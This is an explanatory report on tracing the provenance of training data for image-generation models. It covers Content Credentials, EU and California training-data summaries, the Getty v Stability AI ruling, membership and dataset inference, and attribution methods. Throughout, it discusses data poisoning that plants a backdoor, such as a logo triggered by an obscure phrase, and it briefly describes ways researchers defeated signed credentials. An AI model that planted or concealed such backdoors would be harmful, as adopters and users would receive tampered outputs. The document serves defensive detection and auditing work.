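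Missing credentials are not yet a useful warning sign in web training data, though IPTC hopes they will become one. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) cites a 2018 study that found even ordinary copyright metadata on only 3% of web images. Credentials have spread since then, but a developer who rejected every image without them would probably still lose most of a web dataset.

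Valid credentials can also be wrong. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool rejected it. The standard makes revocation checks optional. The researchers also changed the location data in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating its signature, because the phone had left that part of the file unprotected.

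Sources disagree about how serious these problems are. IPTC maintains that recent versions of the standard have fixed early weaknesses, for instance by requiring secure timestamps. Golaszewski and colleagues examined versions 2.2 to 2.4 and found that an attacker could still replace a timestamp, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Their findings are specific and cover the April 2026 version, so they are stronger evidence than IPTC's general assurance.

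Even with better security, a valid signature would not show whether an image is poisoned. As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out, it shows which key signed the metadata and that the metadata hasn't changed since, but not that the metadata is true. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. An attacker could make subtle changes to a lamp photo in ordinary editing software and export it with a valid credential that truthfully lists it as edited. The training caption may also be in a separate file that the signature doesn't cover.

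A valid credential is still useful, because it links a file to a particular signer and can reveal later changes to the picture. The company should verify it when the file arrives and keep the original file, since resizing the image for training will break its match with the credential. It should also save the result of the check, because Golaszewski and colleagues found an official Arizona image that passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed.

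### Dataset documentation and licences

Someone who downloads a dataset also needs a description of the whole collection. On Hugging Face, the description is usually a dataset card, a page of text about the contents, origin and licence. *Croissant* (2024) introduced a machine-readable format for these descriptions. It builds on Schema.org, a vocabulary that helps search engines interpret web pages.

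A Croissant file lists the dataset's name, creators and licence, the location and format of its files, the structure of its records, and details such as which examples are for training or testing. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) adds fields for information such as how people collected and labelled the data. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that generates these files automatically, but it includes the responsible-AI fields only if the user supplies them. Software can detect a dataset's file formats, but someone who knows how the data was collected and labelled has to record that history.

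A dataset's overall licence entry can also omit conditions that apply to its sources. MONET is licensed under Apache 2.0, but Aubin and colleagues list its two largest sources, LAION and COYO, under CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires users to credit the creator. A Croissant file that gave only MONET's own licence would omit this requirement, so a company should check the licences of a dataset's sources as well as the one on its download page.

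### A record for one of the retailer's photos

The retailer could keep the following record for one of the supplier's 600 photos, which shows a brass table lamp.

| Field | Entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Supplier's delivery folder, file lamp-0417.jpg | Who took the photo, and who handled it before delivery |
| Retrieval date | November 9, 2026, 14:20 UTC | What the folder contained on other days |
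| Content hash | SHA-256 of the original, beginning 7b1e | Whether the file was already poisoned |
| Licence | Supply contract, with permission to train commercial models | Whether the supplier had the right to give that permission |
| Captioner | Supplier's staff: "brass table lamp with linen shade" | Whether the caption is accurate |
| Content Credentials | Valid on arrival, signed by the camera | Whether the scene or the caption is misleading |
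| Later edits | Resized to 1,024 by 768 pixels; new hash begins c40d | Whether the resizing software worked correctly |

Suppose the model draws this lamp with an unfamiliar logo on its base. The retailer can use the hashes to confirm that it still has both the original photo and the resized copy used for training. If the logo is in the original, the retailer can ask the supplier about it. If it is only in the resized copy, the retailer's own software introduced it. If it is in neither, the retailer should examine its other lamp photos, the style adapter and the base model.

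## What developers disclose about their training data

The retailer can keep detailed records only for images it collects itself. It relies on the developer for information about the base model's training images, and the developer may treat its data sources as a trade secret. The EU's AI Act and a California law, AB 2013, now require many developers to publish a summary of their training data, but neither law requires them to list individual images.

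### The EU's training summaries

The AI Act's duty covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A text-to-image model probably qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, according to Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), though borderline models need individual assessment.

The duty to publish training summaries began on August 2, 2025 for new models. Developers have until August 2, 2027 for models that were already on the EU market by that date in 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Enforcement started on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but none of the eight main changes listed in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) moves the dates for training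 summaries. On August 24, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Developers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). They identify the model, give the date of their newest data, and state whether they used under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or over 1 billion training images. They also describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. How much detail they give about a data source depends on its type.

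| Source of the data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large dataset, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names only if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer crawled | The crawlers, the dates, the type of content and the top 10% of domains by volume |
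| Users' data | Which services it came from |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |

Small companies may list fewer domains. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type that the developer used. A developer that used a billion images from public datasets could therefore leave a dataset of 30 million images unnamed.

The form also omits most information about captions. The European Commission excludes AI-written image descriptions from the section on AI-generated data because it treats them as enrichment of existing data. A developer can therefore complete the form without naming the model that captioned its images.

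Open-weight developers have to publish a summary too, even if they use a free and open-source licence. A company that modifies a model enough to become the legal provider of the result must name the original model, but its summary covers only the data used for the modification. The retailer's adapter, trained on 2,000 images, is very unlikely to be a large enough change.

### Three summaries compared

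Black Forest Labs, Adobe and Bria have published summaries of their training data. Black Forest Labs' *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers FLUX 3. Adobe's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) covers Firefly Image Model 5, which is not open-weight. Bria, an Israeli company that trains image models on licensed pictures, describes the data for its FIBO models in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

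| Field | Black Forest Labs: FLUX 3 | Adobe: Firefly Image Model 5 | Bria: FIBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | More than 1 billion | More than 1 billion | 479 million |
| Public datasets | Yes, with one named as an example | Yes, with OpenImages v7 named | No |
| Licensed data | Yes, under "data access agreements" | Yes | Yes, for all images |
| Other private data | Yes, under confidential agreements | Yes, with no description | No |
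| Collected from websites | No | No crawling, but some public-domain images from sites such as Flickr | No |
| Users' data | Yes, from API customers who have not opted out | No | No |
| AI-generated images | Yes, from FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and internal models | Yes, from Firefly Image Model 5 and an internal model | No |

Black Forest Labs entered "N/a" in the list of large public datasets. If that means no dataset supplied more than 3% of its public images, those images came from at least 34 datasets, since 33 could supply at most 99%. The company names only one public dataset, Egocentric-100K, so an adopter can't identify at least 33 others.

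Black Forest Labs also answered "no" when asked about crawling, but that question covers only crawling by the developer or on its behalf. Its suppliers may have collected their images from the web. On copyright opt-outs, the company says only that these suppliers use "a variety of measures" to comply with the law.

Training on customer data could expose the model to poisoning, because anyone who pays for the API can submit prompts and pictures. The company filters this data to reduce personal information but doesn't disclose how much it used or whether it checked for poisoned examples. FLUX 3 was also trained on pictures made by FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, so gaps in the records for those models carry over to FLUX 3.

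Adobe provides more names, but its licensed data is still hard to examine. The field for AI-generated data covers only images that the developer made or commissioned. AI images from stock contributors, like the Midjourney images in Firefly's earlier training data, would fall under licensed data, where the developer only has to answer "yes".

Bria gives an exact image count and says its licensors guarantee that they have the right to license each picture. It also volunteers that FIBO contains an image autoencoder from Alibaba and a text encoder from Hugging Face, both already trained on other data. Bria writes of that data that it "makes no representation as to its provenance." A company could therefore choose FIBO for its licensed images and still run two components trained on data that Bria can't vouch for. Black Forest Labs wrote "None" under model dependencies, but the field covers only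 whether the developer modified an existing general-purpose model, so the answer doesn't rule out borrowed components.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these documents in its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. FIBO received a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, Firefly a C+ and a B+, and FLUX 3 a B and a C. The grades reflect how well a developer documented its data, so a developer could receive high grades even if its dataset were poisoned.

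### Popular models without a summary

Many companies use models for which the Lab could find no published summary. By early December 2026 it had found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that it believes need one. The list includes FLUX.2 [dev] and FLUX.2 [klein], both released after the duty began, and Bria's newer FIBO 1.5. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* (2026) also found no list of data sources for FLUX.2 [dev]. The FLUX 3 summary names only "FLUX 3", so a company using FLUX 3 Image Klein should ask whether it applies to that model.

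The tracker contains no summary from Stability AI or Alibaba. Stable Diffusion 3.5 came out in 2024, so Stability AI has until August 2027 to publish its summary. If Qwen-Image-2.1 meets the EU's definition and Alibaba offers it in the EU, Alibaba has no such extension for that model.

Adopters may also have trouble finding summaries that do exist. In *Enforcement day is here!* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reported that some were several links deep or on pages unrelated to the model. It also found that none of the developers it had assessed by August named the specific websites they crawled, although the template asks for them.

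### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their datasets, as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* explains. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether any of the data is under copyright. The law has no exemption for open-weight models. It covers fine-tuning that materially changes a system, so the retailer may need to publish a summary if Californians can use its tool.

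A developer's disclosure can contain very little. Black Forest Labs' *Training Data Disclosure* (2026), its California disclosure, covers the whole FLUX family in three short paragraphs. It mentions private data from third parties, work by paid contractors, usage data and synthetic data, but names no dataset and does not address whether the data includes copyrighted works. It also omits public datasets, which the company's EU summary confirms FLUX 3 used. The California disclosure dates from June, five weeks before FLUX 3 came out, which may explain the difference. An adopter can learn more by reading both documents when they exist.

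The law may not survive in its present form. xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued to block it, arguing among other things that information about its training data is a trade secret. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, a federal judge refused on March 4, 2026 to suspend the law while the case continues. The judge found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), CAIDP expected a ruling on the appeal later in the year.

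### The dispute over listing individual works

Photographers and picture agencies want to know whether a developer used their works, but neither law requires developers to tell them. Another California bill, AB 412, would have required developers to document the copyrighted material they used for training and to give copyright holders a way to find out whether their works were included (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)*, 2026).

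The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, told a Senate hearing that owners often cannot find out whether their work has been used unless they have an agreement with the developer, according to a transcript from CalMatters. An owner who doesn't know can't easily ask for payment or decide whether to sue. The EU's broad categories don't solve this problem, and Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for replacing exact figures on dataset size and composition with approximate ranges.

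The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed AB 412. Writing to the Senate for the foundation, Alajaji (2026) argued that the ownership records developers would need often don't exist, and that pending lawsuits show copyright holders already have ways to protect themselves. The first objection is strong for web photographs. Copyright arises automatically, so most owners never register their pictures, and a photographer may have sold the rights without leaving any public record.

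This objection is weaker if owners submit the picture they are asking about. A developer that kept image hashes could then search for a match without first working out who owns every file. However, an exact hash would miss resized copies, and the developer would still need proof that the person asking owns the work. The European Commission recommends a limited, voluntary version in which a rightsholder asks whether the developer scraped a particular website and the developer answers in good faith.

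Bauer-Kahan accepted amendments that narrowed the bill, but a Senate committee held it back on August 13, 2026, according to the status record for the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026). The session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

### What Getty Images v Stability AI decided

A lawsuit can uncover facts that a developer would not publish voluntarily, but a court decides only the claims before it. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London for training Stable Diffusion on its pictures. During the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training took place in the UK. It dropped its claims about training and about copyright in the model's outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *United Kingdom*.

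The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by distributing the model there. On November 4, 2025, the High Court ruled that it had not. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an "article" under the relevant law. But according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty's UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the model was not an infringing copy because its weights had never stored copies of the copyrighted works, even though training on those works had altered the weights.

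Ward Hadaway's *Getty Images v Stability AI High Court judgment* notes evidence that Stability AI had trained on Getty's images outside the UK. The court found limited trade mark infringement because some images generated by early versions of the model contained marks resembling Getty's watermarks. It did not rule on whether the training was lawful, and its judgment doesn't list the images in the dataset.

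The copyright ruling may change on appeal. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge let Getty appeal it but refused Stability AI permission to appeal the trade mark finding. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. Because Getty dropped its training claim, the appeal won't settle whether such training would be lawful in the UK.

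The watermarks are also relevant to poisoning, although nobody planted them to attack the model. They suggest that a mark repeated across many training images can reappear in generated ones. Poisoning also works by altering the weights during training, so the finding that the weights store no copies does not rule it out.

### Using disclosures for copyright and poison checks

An adopter can reasonably compare developers on copyright using their published summaries. Bria's claim that it licensed every image is specific enough to write into a contract, along with a promise to cover losses if the claim is false. Adobe's summary gives the adopter at least one dataset licence to check. For FLUX 3, the adopter would have to ask which suppliers provided the images and what rights they granted. The adopter could not check a particular photograph using any of the three summaries.

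The summaries are much less useful for finding poison. The template has no fields for image hashes, download dates or the results of any poison screening, and its section on removing illegal content would not cover a harmless-looking photo of a lamp with altered pixels. Under the EU's 3% rule, a developer could also leave a dataset unnamed even if it were 30,000 times the size of the set of 1,000 poisoned images that Carlini and colleagues tested.

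Naming a dataset still helps users if someone later discovers that it was poisoned. If researchers found tampered images in OpenImages v7, users of Firefly Image Model 5 would know to ask Adobe whether it had trained on them. Bria says it records the origin of every image, so it should be able to trace pictures from a compromised supplier. A company using FLUX.2 [dev] would have no published list to consult, but it could ask Black Forest Labs or run statistical tests on the model.

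## What a finished model reveals about its training data

A company that can't obtain a list of training images can run statistical tests on the model. Membership inference checks whether a given image was in the training data. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output. These tasks need separate methods, because an image can be in the training data without noticeably affecting a particular output.

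If researchers published a set of poisoned images they had found on the web, the retailer would want to know whether the developer had trained the base model on them. If its own model drew a lamp with an unfamiliar logo, the retailer would want to know which photos to remove.

### Testing a single image

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the denoising loss on the training images, so the loss should be lower on those images than on similar images outside the training set. The simplest membership test relies on this difference. The tester computes the loss on the candidate image and its caption as in a training step, but without adjusting the weights, then repeats this with fresh noise and averages the results. If the average is below a chosen threshold, the tester classifies the candidate as a training image.

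Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024) report in *CDI* that the test works best with a moderate amount of noise, around time step 100 of 1,000. Below step 50, the noise is easy to estimate for almost any image, and above step 300, too little of the image remains.

To choose the threshold, the tester needs some images that were definitely not in the training data. A common choice is the threshold that wrongly flags 1% of them as training images. Random guessing at that rate would also flag 1% of the training images, so a useful test has to flag many more of those.

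Existing tests can barely detect which images a large model was trained on. Dubiński and colleagues tried four tests on eight models trained on ImageNet or COCO, two standard photo collections. At a false positive rate of 1%, the simple loss test identified 1.6% of the training images on average. The best test, which compares the network's noise estimates for a clean and a noisy version of the image, averaged 2.2% and reached 5.6% on one model.

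If the retailer used that best test on 2,000 photos, 1,000 of which were in the base model's training data, it would flag about 22 of the training images and 10 of the others. Nearly a third of the flagged images would be false positives, and the test would miss about 978 training images.

*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) traces the much better results reported in earlier papers to two flaws in the experiments. Some researchers trained small models for hundreds of passes over the same images, which lowers the loss on those images far more than the single pass typical of large models. Others took the training images from one collection and the comparison images from another, so a test could succeed by telling the collections apart.

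The choice of comparison images strongly affected two loss-based tests for identifying Stable Diffusion 1.5's training images. With training images from LAION and comparison images from COCO, the tests found 29% and 31% of the training images at a false positive rate of 1%. When Liang and You took both sets from LAION, each test found 1.3%. They also trained an ordinary image classifier to separate the LAION and COCO images without using Stable Diffusion. It correctly identified 90% of the training images, with a false positive rate of 12%.

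Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily make a single image easier to detect. Liang and You also tested Kohaku-XL-Epsilon, a version of SDXL that its developer had fine-tuned in one pass over 5.2 million comic images. The loss-based tests again did no better than guessing. One pass lowers the loss on an image only slightly, and the random noise in the test can easily hide such a small difference.

These results are from 2024, but *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) still describes most single-image tests as only slightly better than guessing on fair benchmarks. Researchers keep proposing new tests, such as the one in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference* (2026), so a reliable one may yet appear.

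### Pooling evidence from many images

Dataset inference tests whether a model's training data included a particular collection of images. It combines evidence from many images because a difference too small to detect in one can become clear in the average of a thousand. Dubiński and colleagues developed a version for diffusion models called CDI (Copyrighted Data Identification).

CDI needs two sets of images of equal size. The suspect set contains published images that the developer may have trained on. The comparison set contains unpublished images from the same source, such as a photographer's unused shots from the same sessions. For each image, the tester computes several membership signals. For one of these, the tester replaces the most influential fifth of the latent with noise and measures how well the network restores it. The network should do this better for training images.

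The tester then fits a simple statistical model that combines the signals into one score. To avoid scoring images with a model fitted to them, the tester divides the data into five parts, fits the statistical model on four, scores the fifth, and repeats with a different part left out until every image has a score. A t-test, which compares two averages relative to how much the scores vary, then shows whether the suspect images score significantly higher.

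A rough calculation shows why the number of images matters. Suppose the average scores of the two sets differ by $d$ standard deviations and each set has $n$ images. The test statistic is then approximately

$$t = d\sqrt{n/2}$$

A one-sided test at the 1% level requires $t$ to exceed about 2.33. If $d$ is 0.1, a difference too small to be useful for judging a single image, about 1,090 images in each set are enough. Halving $d$ quadruples the number of images needed.

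In the experiments, the required number depended heavily on the model and its training data.

| Model tested | Training data | Suspect images needed |
|---|---|---|
| U-ViT256-T2I-Deep | COCO, 80,000 images | 70 |
| U-ViT256-T2I | COCO, 80,000 images | 200 |
| DiT512 | ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 1,000 |
| DiT256 | ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 2,000 |
| LDM256 | ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 6,000 |

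These figures are for a p-value below 0.01. If the developer had not used the suspect images, a difference this large would appear less than 1% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues call this more than 99% confidence, but it doesn't mean there is a 99% probability that the developer used the images. That probability also depends on how likely such use was beforehand. When they tested sets containing no training images, the average p-values were around 0.4, so the method correctly found no evidence of use.

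The test can also work when the developer used only part of the collection. For some models, it still gave a significant result when more than half of the suspect images were not in the training data, provided there were enough suspect images.

The test needs more suspect images as the training set grows. ImageNet is tiny beside the billion or more images behind FLUX 3, so testing a model trained on that many could take far more than 6,000 suspect images. A poisoning attack may involve fewer images than the test needs. Carlini and colleagues used only 1,000 in their experiment on LAION-400M.

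Another obstacle is finding suitable comparison images that the model wasn't trained on. The retailer could use unpublished studio shots to test whether a developer had trained on its catalogue, but it would have no equivalent for a stranger's web images. If it used newer photos with different lighting, the test might only detect the difference in lighting.

Łapacz and colleagues avoid the need for unpublished images by generating substitutes. Their method, NU-DUI, makes an altered version of every suspect image with a different type of generator from the model under test. It also passes the original suspect images through that generator's autoencoder, so both sets contain similar digital artefacts. It then models the scores of the suspect set as a mixture:

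$$p_U(s) = \pi\, p_M(s) + (1-\pi)\, p_N(s)$$

Here $p_U$ is the distribution of scores $s$ in the suspect set, and $p_M$ and $p_N$ are the distributions for training images and for the substitutes. The method estimates $\pi$, the share of the suspect images that the developer used.

NU-DUI worked well on four autoregressive models, which generate a picture piece by piece. With 1,000 suspect images, its average error was about 6 to 13 percentage points. The error was 22 to 28 points on the one diffusion model in the study, so if the developer had used half of a collection, the method could easily estimate 25% or 75%. Using real unpublished images as the comparison set reduced the error on that model to between 7 and 10 points. The experiments didn't test the case where the developer used none of the images, so the method can't show that a model wasn't trained on a poisoned collection.

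### Marking a dataset before release

Someone who publishes a dataset can mark it so that they can later test whether a model was trained on it. The publisher adds a faint pattern to the images, which a model trained on them may learn to reproduce. The publisher can then generate pictures with a suspect model and run a detector for the pattern. The pattern can also be linked to a particular phrase, so that it appears only when the prompt contains that phrase. This is technically a backdoor, but a harmless one meant to prove that the data was used.

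The Getty watermarks that early versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced acted like an accidental mark of this kind.

The strength of the evidence from a mark depends on the detector's false-positive rate. Suppose the detector finds the mark in 5% of pictures from models that never trained on the marked images, and in 20 of 100 pictures from the suspect model. If the suspect model had not trained on them either, the chance of 20 or more detections would be about one in ten million. The images' owner would need to measure the 5% rate on comparable models, because a style that happens to resemble the mark could raise it.

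This test can work through an API, since the owner needs only generated images. But Łapacz and colleagues point out that someone has to add the mark before training, which rules out the test for most outside auditors. Marking a copy also doesn't help identify models trained on earlier, unmarked copies.

A developer can try to remove marks by cleaning the images before training. Dubiński and colleagues list such "purification" among the weaknesses of protective changes to images, though they don't measure how often it succeeds. An owner should therefore test whether a mark survives both ordinary resizing and recompression and deliberate cleaning. If the owner finds no mark in a model's pictures, the developer may have removed it, or the marked images may have been too small a share of the training data to leave a trace.

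Marks can also complicate the search for poisoned images. If the retailer's supplier marked its 600 photos to detect misuse, the retailer's model could learn the pattern, and a screening tool might flag the photos as tampered with. The retailer should ask suppliers about marks before training.

### Defining what caused a picture

Proving that an image was in the training data does not show that it caused a particular output. To establish that, a developer would remove the image, train a new model on the rest, and generate the picture again. If the result changes, the removed image mattered. For a generated picture, the effect of removing a set of images $S$ from the training data $D$ is

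$$\Delta(S) = d\big(G(\theta_D, c, \epsilon),\; G(\theta_{D \setminus S}, c, \epsilon)\big)$$

where $G$ is the generated picture, $\theta_D$ and $\theta_{D \setminus S}$ are the weights trained with and without $S$, $c$ is the prompt, $\epsilon$ is the starting noise, and $d$ is a measure of the difference between two pictures. The prompt and noise have to stay the same, or they could account for the change. This comparison is possible because separately trained diffusion models often produce very similar pictures from the same noise if their training data is similar.

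Chen's *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* measures how much a model's output changes when a particular training example is included or excluded.

The choice of $S$ can change the answer. If the retailer's training set contains 20 photos with the same planted logo, the model would probably still learn the logo from the other 19 after any one was removed. A retailer that tested each photo this way could wrongly conclude that none of them mattered. Removing all 20 at once would show their combined effect.

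### Approximating removal by unlearning

Retraining a large model for every possible set of images would take far too much computation. One alternative is unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves roughly as if it had been trained without certain data. In *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024) found a way to do this once per generated picture instead of once per training image.

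They reverse the roles of the two. Their method unlearns the generated picture by changing the weights to increase its loss, with a penalty that limits damage to everything else. It then measures how much the loss has risen on each training image:

$$\tau(\hat z, z) = L(z, \theta_{-\hat z}) - L(z, \theta_0)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the generated picture with its prompt, $z$ is a training image with its caption, $\theta_0$ are the original weights, and $\theta_{-\hat z}$ are the weights after unlearning. Training images with the largest increases get the highest scores, on the assumption that they share what the model needed to make the picture.

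Wang and colleagues checked the scores by retraining. They used 110 generated pictures and a training set of 118,287 COCO images. For each picture, they removed the 500 highest-scoring images, or 0.42% of the data, and trained a new model from scratch. The loss on the generated picture rose by 0.0056, compared with 0.0035 after they removed 500 random images. Removing the images scored highest by another method, D-TRAK, raised the loss almost as much and changed the regenerated pictures more, measured by pixel difference.

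Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) reimplemented Wang's method in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* and found that it performed close to chance on three datasets. Their own method, MUCS, also unlearns the generated picture, but keeps training on the real dataset at the same time and stops once the loss on the picture approaches that of an untrained model.

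MUCS also compares the two models using exactly the same noise. If $L_1$ is the original model's loss on a training image and $L_2$ is the loss after unlearning, the score is the average of

$$\frac{L_2 - L_1}{|L_2| + |L_1|}$$

over 100 fixed combinations of noise and noise level. Without the fixed noise, performance fell by 19% on COCO, because random variation hid much of the effect of unlearning.

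To score each method, Serrà and colleagues removed the 2% of training images it ranked highest for each of 20 generated pictures, up to 40% of the data in total, and retrained the model. They also retrained after removing randomly chosen images. The score is an AUC, here the probability that a picture changes more after removing the top-ranked images than after removing random ones, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

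| Method | CIFAR-10, small photos | ArtBench10, artworks | COCO, captioned photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUCS | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Wang and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

MUCS was clearly better on the first two datasets. On COCO, the one dataset with text captions, it was only slightly better than picking the training images that looked most like the generated one. The low scores for Wang's method don't fully discredit its earlier good results, because Serrà and colleagues used different models, smaller images and their own implementation. But the scores do show that the method may not work on a new model without careful adjustment.

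An adopter may care more about groups of training images than individual ones. The retailer, for example, would want to know whether the logo came from its supplier. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) unlearns one group of training images at a time, then uses a standard approximation to compare the probabilities that the original and altered models assign to the generated picture. A large drop in probability after unlearning suggests that the group contributed.

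Murata and colleagues compared GUDA with actual retraining on CIFAR-10, using ten groups. The two methods identified the same most influential group for 72.7% of 2,048 pictures. GUDA took about two hours, while retraining took 208. CLIP similarity matched retraining for 66.2% of the pictures and took less than a minute.

Another test used Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned on 60 artistic styles, and the task was to identify the most influential of 16 styles. This was harder. GUDA agreed with retraining in 45.6% of cases, CLIP similarity in 33.8%, and Wang's method, which wasn't designed for groups, in 4.7%. Random guessing would score about 6%. If GUDA were similarly accurate at tracing suppliers' data, a company that relied on it to blame a supplier would choose the wrong one more often than the right one.

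### Attribution decay

All these methods assume that some part of the training data was responsible for a given output. *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) tested that assumption and found that it holds less well as the training set grows. The study, published in *Nature Communications* in August, measures what happens when a developer actually removes each image, person or artist in turn.

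Researchers built what they call a diffusion ensemble to avoid retraining thousands of models. It averages the predictions of several diffusion models at every denoising step, each trained separately on a different part of the data. To remove all of an image's influence, the researchers switch off every model that trained on it, leaving only models that never used the image.

To make it possible to remove one image without losing another entirely, Dai and Gifford give each image a different code of 0s and 1s, with the same number of 1s in every code. A 1 in the third position, for example, means the third component trains on that image. With four components and two 1s per code, there are six possible codes: 1100, 1010, 1001, 0110, 0101 and 0011. Removing the image with code 1100 means switching off the first two components. Every other code has a 1 in the third or fourth position, so every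 other image still has some influence.

The number of available codes grows quickly with the number of components. Twenty components with ten 1s per code allow 184,756 codes, enough in principle for the 162,770 images in the study's largest dataset. Retraining would require a separate model for each image.

For each generated picture, the researchers produced all the alternatives that would result from removing one unit of data. They call the largest change the counterfactual radius:

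$$CR(y) = \max_i\, d(y, y'_i)$$

Here $y$ is the original picture and $y'_i$ is the version generated without unit $i$, from the same prompt and noise. A unit could be one image, all images of one person, or all works by one artist. A small radius means no single unit made much difference. The researchers measured $d$ as the difference in pixels and also, using the image-text model OpenCLIP, as the difference in meaning.

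They trained 24 ensembles on subsets of seven public datasets, ranging from 256 to 162,770 images. The average radius shrank as an inverse power law, so each tenfold increase in training images reduced it by about the same factor. The fit was fairly close for pixels ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 is perfect) and looser for meaning ($R^2 = 0.59$).

Removing all of one artist's work gave the same pattern. In one experiment, Dai and Gifford trained a model on public-domain works by 744 artists, then produced 744 versions of a generated picture, each showing what the result would have been without one of the artists. Across the ensembles that treated each artist as a unit, the radius was significantly smaller with the larger training set.

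In one study, a model trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose closest match in the training data was *Man in Prayer*, a painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's work changed the picture significantly. A model trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture that most resembled a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left it largely unchanged. An investigator relying on that resemblance would have wrongly attributed the picture to Jones's work. Such false attributions became more common as the datasets grew.

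The researchers also tested other explanations. To check whether the ensemble caused the effect, they trained 1,282 ordinary models on 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time, and the radius still fell. It also fell when they removed the same proportion of a small and a large dataset, when they trained on each image the same number of times, and when they used text prompts.

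The word "unattributable" in the title is stronger than some of the results support. In a test with pure black-and-white digits, only 14 of 3,731 pictures stayed identical whatever the researchers removed. Most changed slightly, and whether a small change counts as influence is a matter of judgement.

### Whether the decay extends to commercial models

Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing a picture to one training unit is practically impossible for contemporary models. This is a long extrapolation, because commercial training sets can exceed a billion images, over 6,000 times the largest in their study. Commercial models are also not ensembles like those in the study, which average several components and so could dilute an unusual image that one large model would reproduce more strongly. The check with ordinary models covered only simple digits and small datasets.

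Serrà and colleagues provide some independent support. They retrained ordinary diffusion models from scratch after randomly removing 40% of the data, and the new models produced very similar pictures from the same noise. If removing that much data has so little effect, one typical image is unlikely to matter much. Dai and Gifford plausibly suggest that this is because large datasets contain the same useful features many times.

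However, removing the group of images that MUCS selected changed the generated pictures much more than removing random ones. Dai and Gifford accept this and limit their conclusion to single images, people and artists. They also note that large models produce near copies of training images at a rate of roughly one in a million, and that these copies can still be attributable.

Poisoned images may be another exception. If an attacker teaches a model to draw a logo in response to an obscure phrase, the rest of the dataset contains no examples of that response. Removing all the poisoned images would probably remove the behaviour even from a large model, although removing one might not. Dai and Gifford tested ordinary pictures, so their results don't show that a backdoor is untraceable.

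The study also matters for copyright. In MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026), law professor James Grimmelmann concludes that courts will need other ways to tell copying from coincidence. Gifford suggests that companies could redesign their models to show that an output doesn't depend on any one person's work. An adopter can't measure that dependence in a downloaded model, because normal training lets every image affect the same weights.

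### Tracing influence in a small fine-tuning set

Individual images should have more influence in a small fine-tuning set, and the evidence supports this. Dai and Gifford found the largest radii with their smallest datasets. Wang and colleagues also tested their method on 20 versions of Stable Diffusion, each customised with one or a few images. Given a generated picture, the method had to find the customising images among 100,000 from LAION. It did about as well as specially trained image-matching tools when the images showed an object, and much better when they showed an artist's style.

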